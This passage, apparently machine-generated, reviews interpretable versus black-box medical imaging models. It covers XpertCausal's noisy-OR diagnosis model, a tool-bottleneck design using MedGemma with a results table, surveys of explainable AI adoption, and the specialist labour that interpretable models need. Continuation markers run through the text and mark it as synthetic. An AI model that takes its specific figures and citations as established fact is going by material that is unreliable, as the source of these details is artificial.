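where λ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason, and the product covers each disease present, with η the chance that the disease causes the finding. If pneumonia causes a cloudy patch 60 percent of the time, heart failure 30 percent and anything else 10 percent, a patient with both diseases has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 75 percent chance of showing one. The model then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the findings to the diseases.

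XpertCausal had an AUC of 0.80, against 0.68 for an ordinary network with the same backbone. This lead is less impressive than it looks, because the findings and diagnoses came from the same written reports, and the ordinary network learned only from the diagnoses. One of the eleven "findings", infection, is also close to a diagnosis of pneumonia. A better comparison is with a version of XpertCausal that had identical concept scores but could link any finding to any disease, which had an AUC of 0.76. Allowing only the links that a radiologist considered plausible therefore raised the AUC by about 0.03.

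General medical models that handle both images and text could in principle make such specialised designs unnecessary. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several in *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, using three tasks that covered detecting tumours in tissue samples and classifying skin lesions. Without task-specific training, Google's medical model, MedGemma, did no better than guessing on any of them. In the researchers' own design, MedGemma only chooses which measuring tools to use, such as one that outlines cell nuclei, and a trained network combines the tools' results.

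| Test | MedGemma, zero-shot | Ordinary network, trained | Tool bottleneck, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue (accuracy, percent) | 50.0 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Benign or malignant skin lesion (AUC × 100) | 44.4 | 78.4 | 77.5 |
| Type of skin lesion (AUC × 100) | 48.7 | 91.2 | 91.7 |

The tool bottleneck matched or beat the ordinary network on two tasks and was slightly behind on the other. The comparison with MedGemma is uneven because only the other two models had trained on these tasks. But LLaVA-Med, another medical model, reached only 66.2 percent on tumour tissue even after fine-tuning. None of the general models in the study is close to the strongest systems of late 2026, so the result may already be out of date. The tool bottleneck is also only partly interpretable, because doctors can inspect the outlined nuclei but not how an opaque network turns them into a diagnosis.

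### What organisations choose

Few medical researchers build interpretable models, even when they want explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found only 21 that used models designed to be interpretable from the start. Nine of these put constraints on deep networks, and three used additive or sparse linear models. These figures describe published research, not the software hospitals use.

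*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an early study of organisations, drew on about twenty interviews in technology and finance about what data scientists wanted from explanation tools. It also drew on interviews with about thirty people at some twenty organisations about explanations already in use. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than average. The interviews also took place before general-purpose language models became common at work, so they are a poor guide to current practice.

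*Applications, image analysis, and interpretation of computer vision in medical imaging* calls opacity the biggest barrier to using deep learning in clinics. If that were true, one would expect more interest in interpretable models. Hospitals have also adopted software without good evidence that it helps. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues point out that older systems for flagging suspicious areas on mammograms spread widely, although an influential 2015 study found that they did not improve diagnosis. Hospital purchases are therefore weak evidence of which designs work best.

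Accuracy is sometimes a good reason to choose the black box. A clinic that cares only about predicting breast cancer should prefer Mirai to AsymMirai, and one that classifies skin lesions from a familiar population should prefer an ordinary network to KnoBo. For classifying lump margins and EEG patterns, accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer the black box.

In those cases, specialists' time is probably a larger obstacle than computing power. IAIA-BL needed a radiologist to label margins and mark images by hand, and XpertCausal needed one to decide which findings go with which diseases. By contrast, IAIA-BL trained in 50 hours on one chip, the EEG model trained in four hours on two, and XpertCausal ran on a graphics card made for home computers. The need for specialists fits the argument by Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues that organisations choose ready-made models because they lack the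 staff to build interpretable ones.

Language models can now do part of the work of listing concepts, as they did for KnoBo. Two medical students rated a sample of its X-ray concepts 3.7 out of 4 for relevance to diagnosis, but only 2.8 for whether someone could verify them in an image. An organisation using such a list would still need an expert to remove the concepts that nobody can verify in an image.
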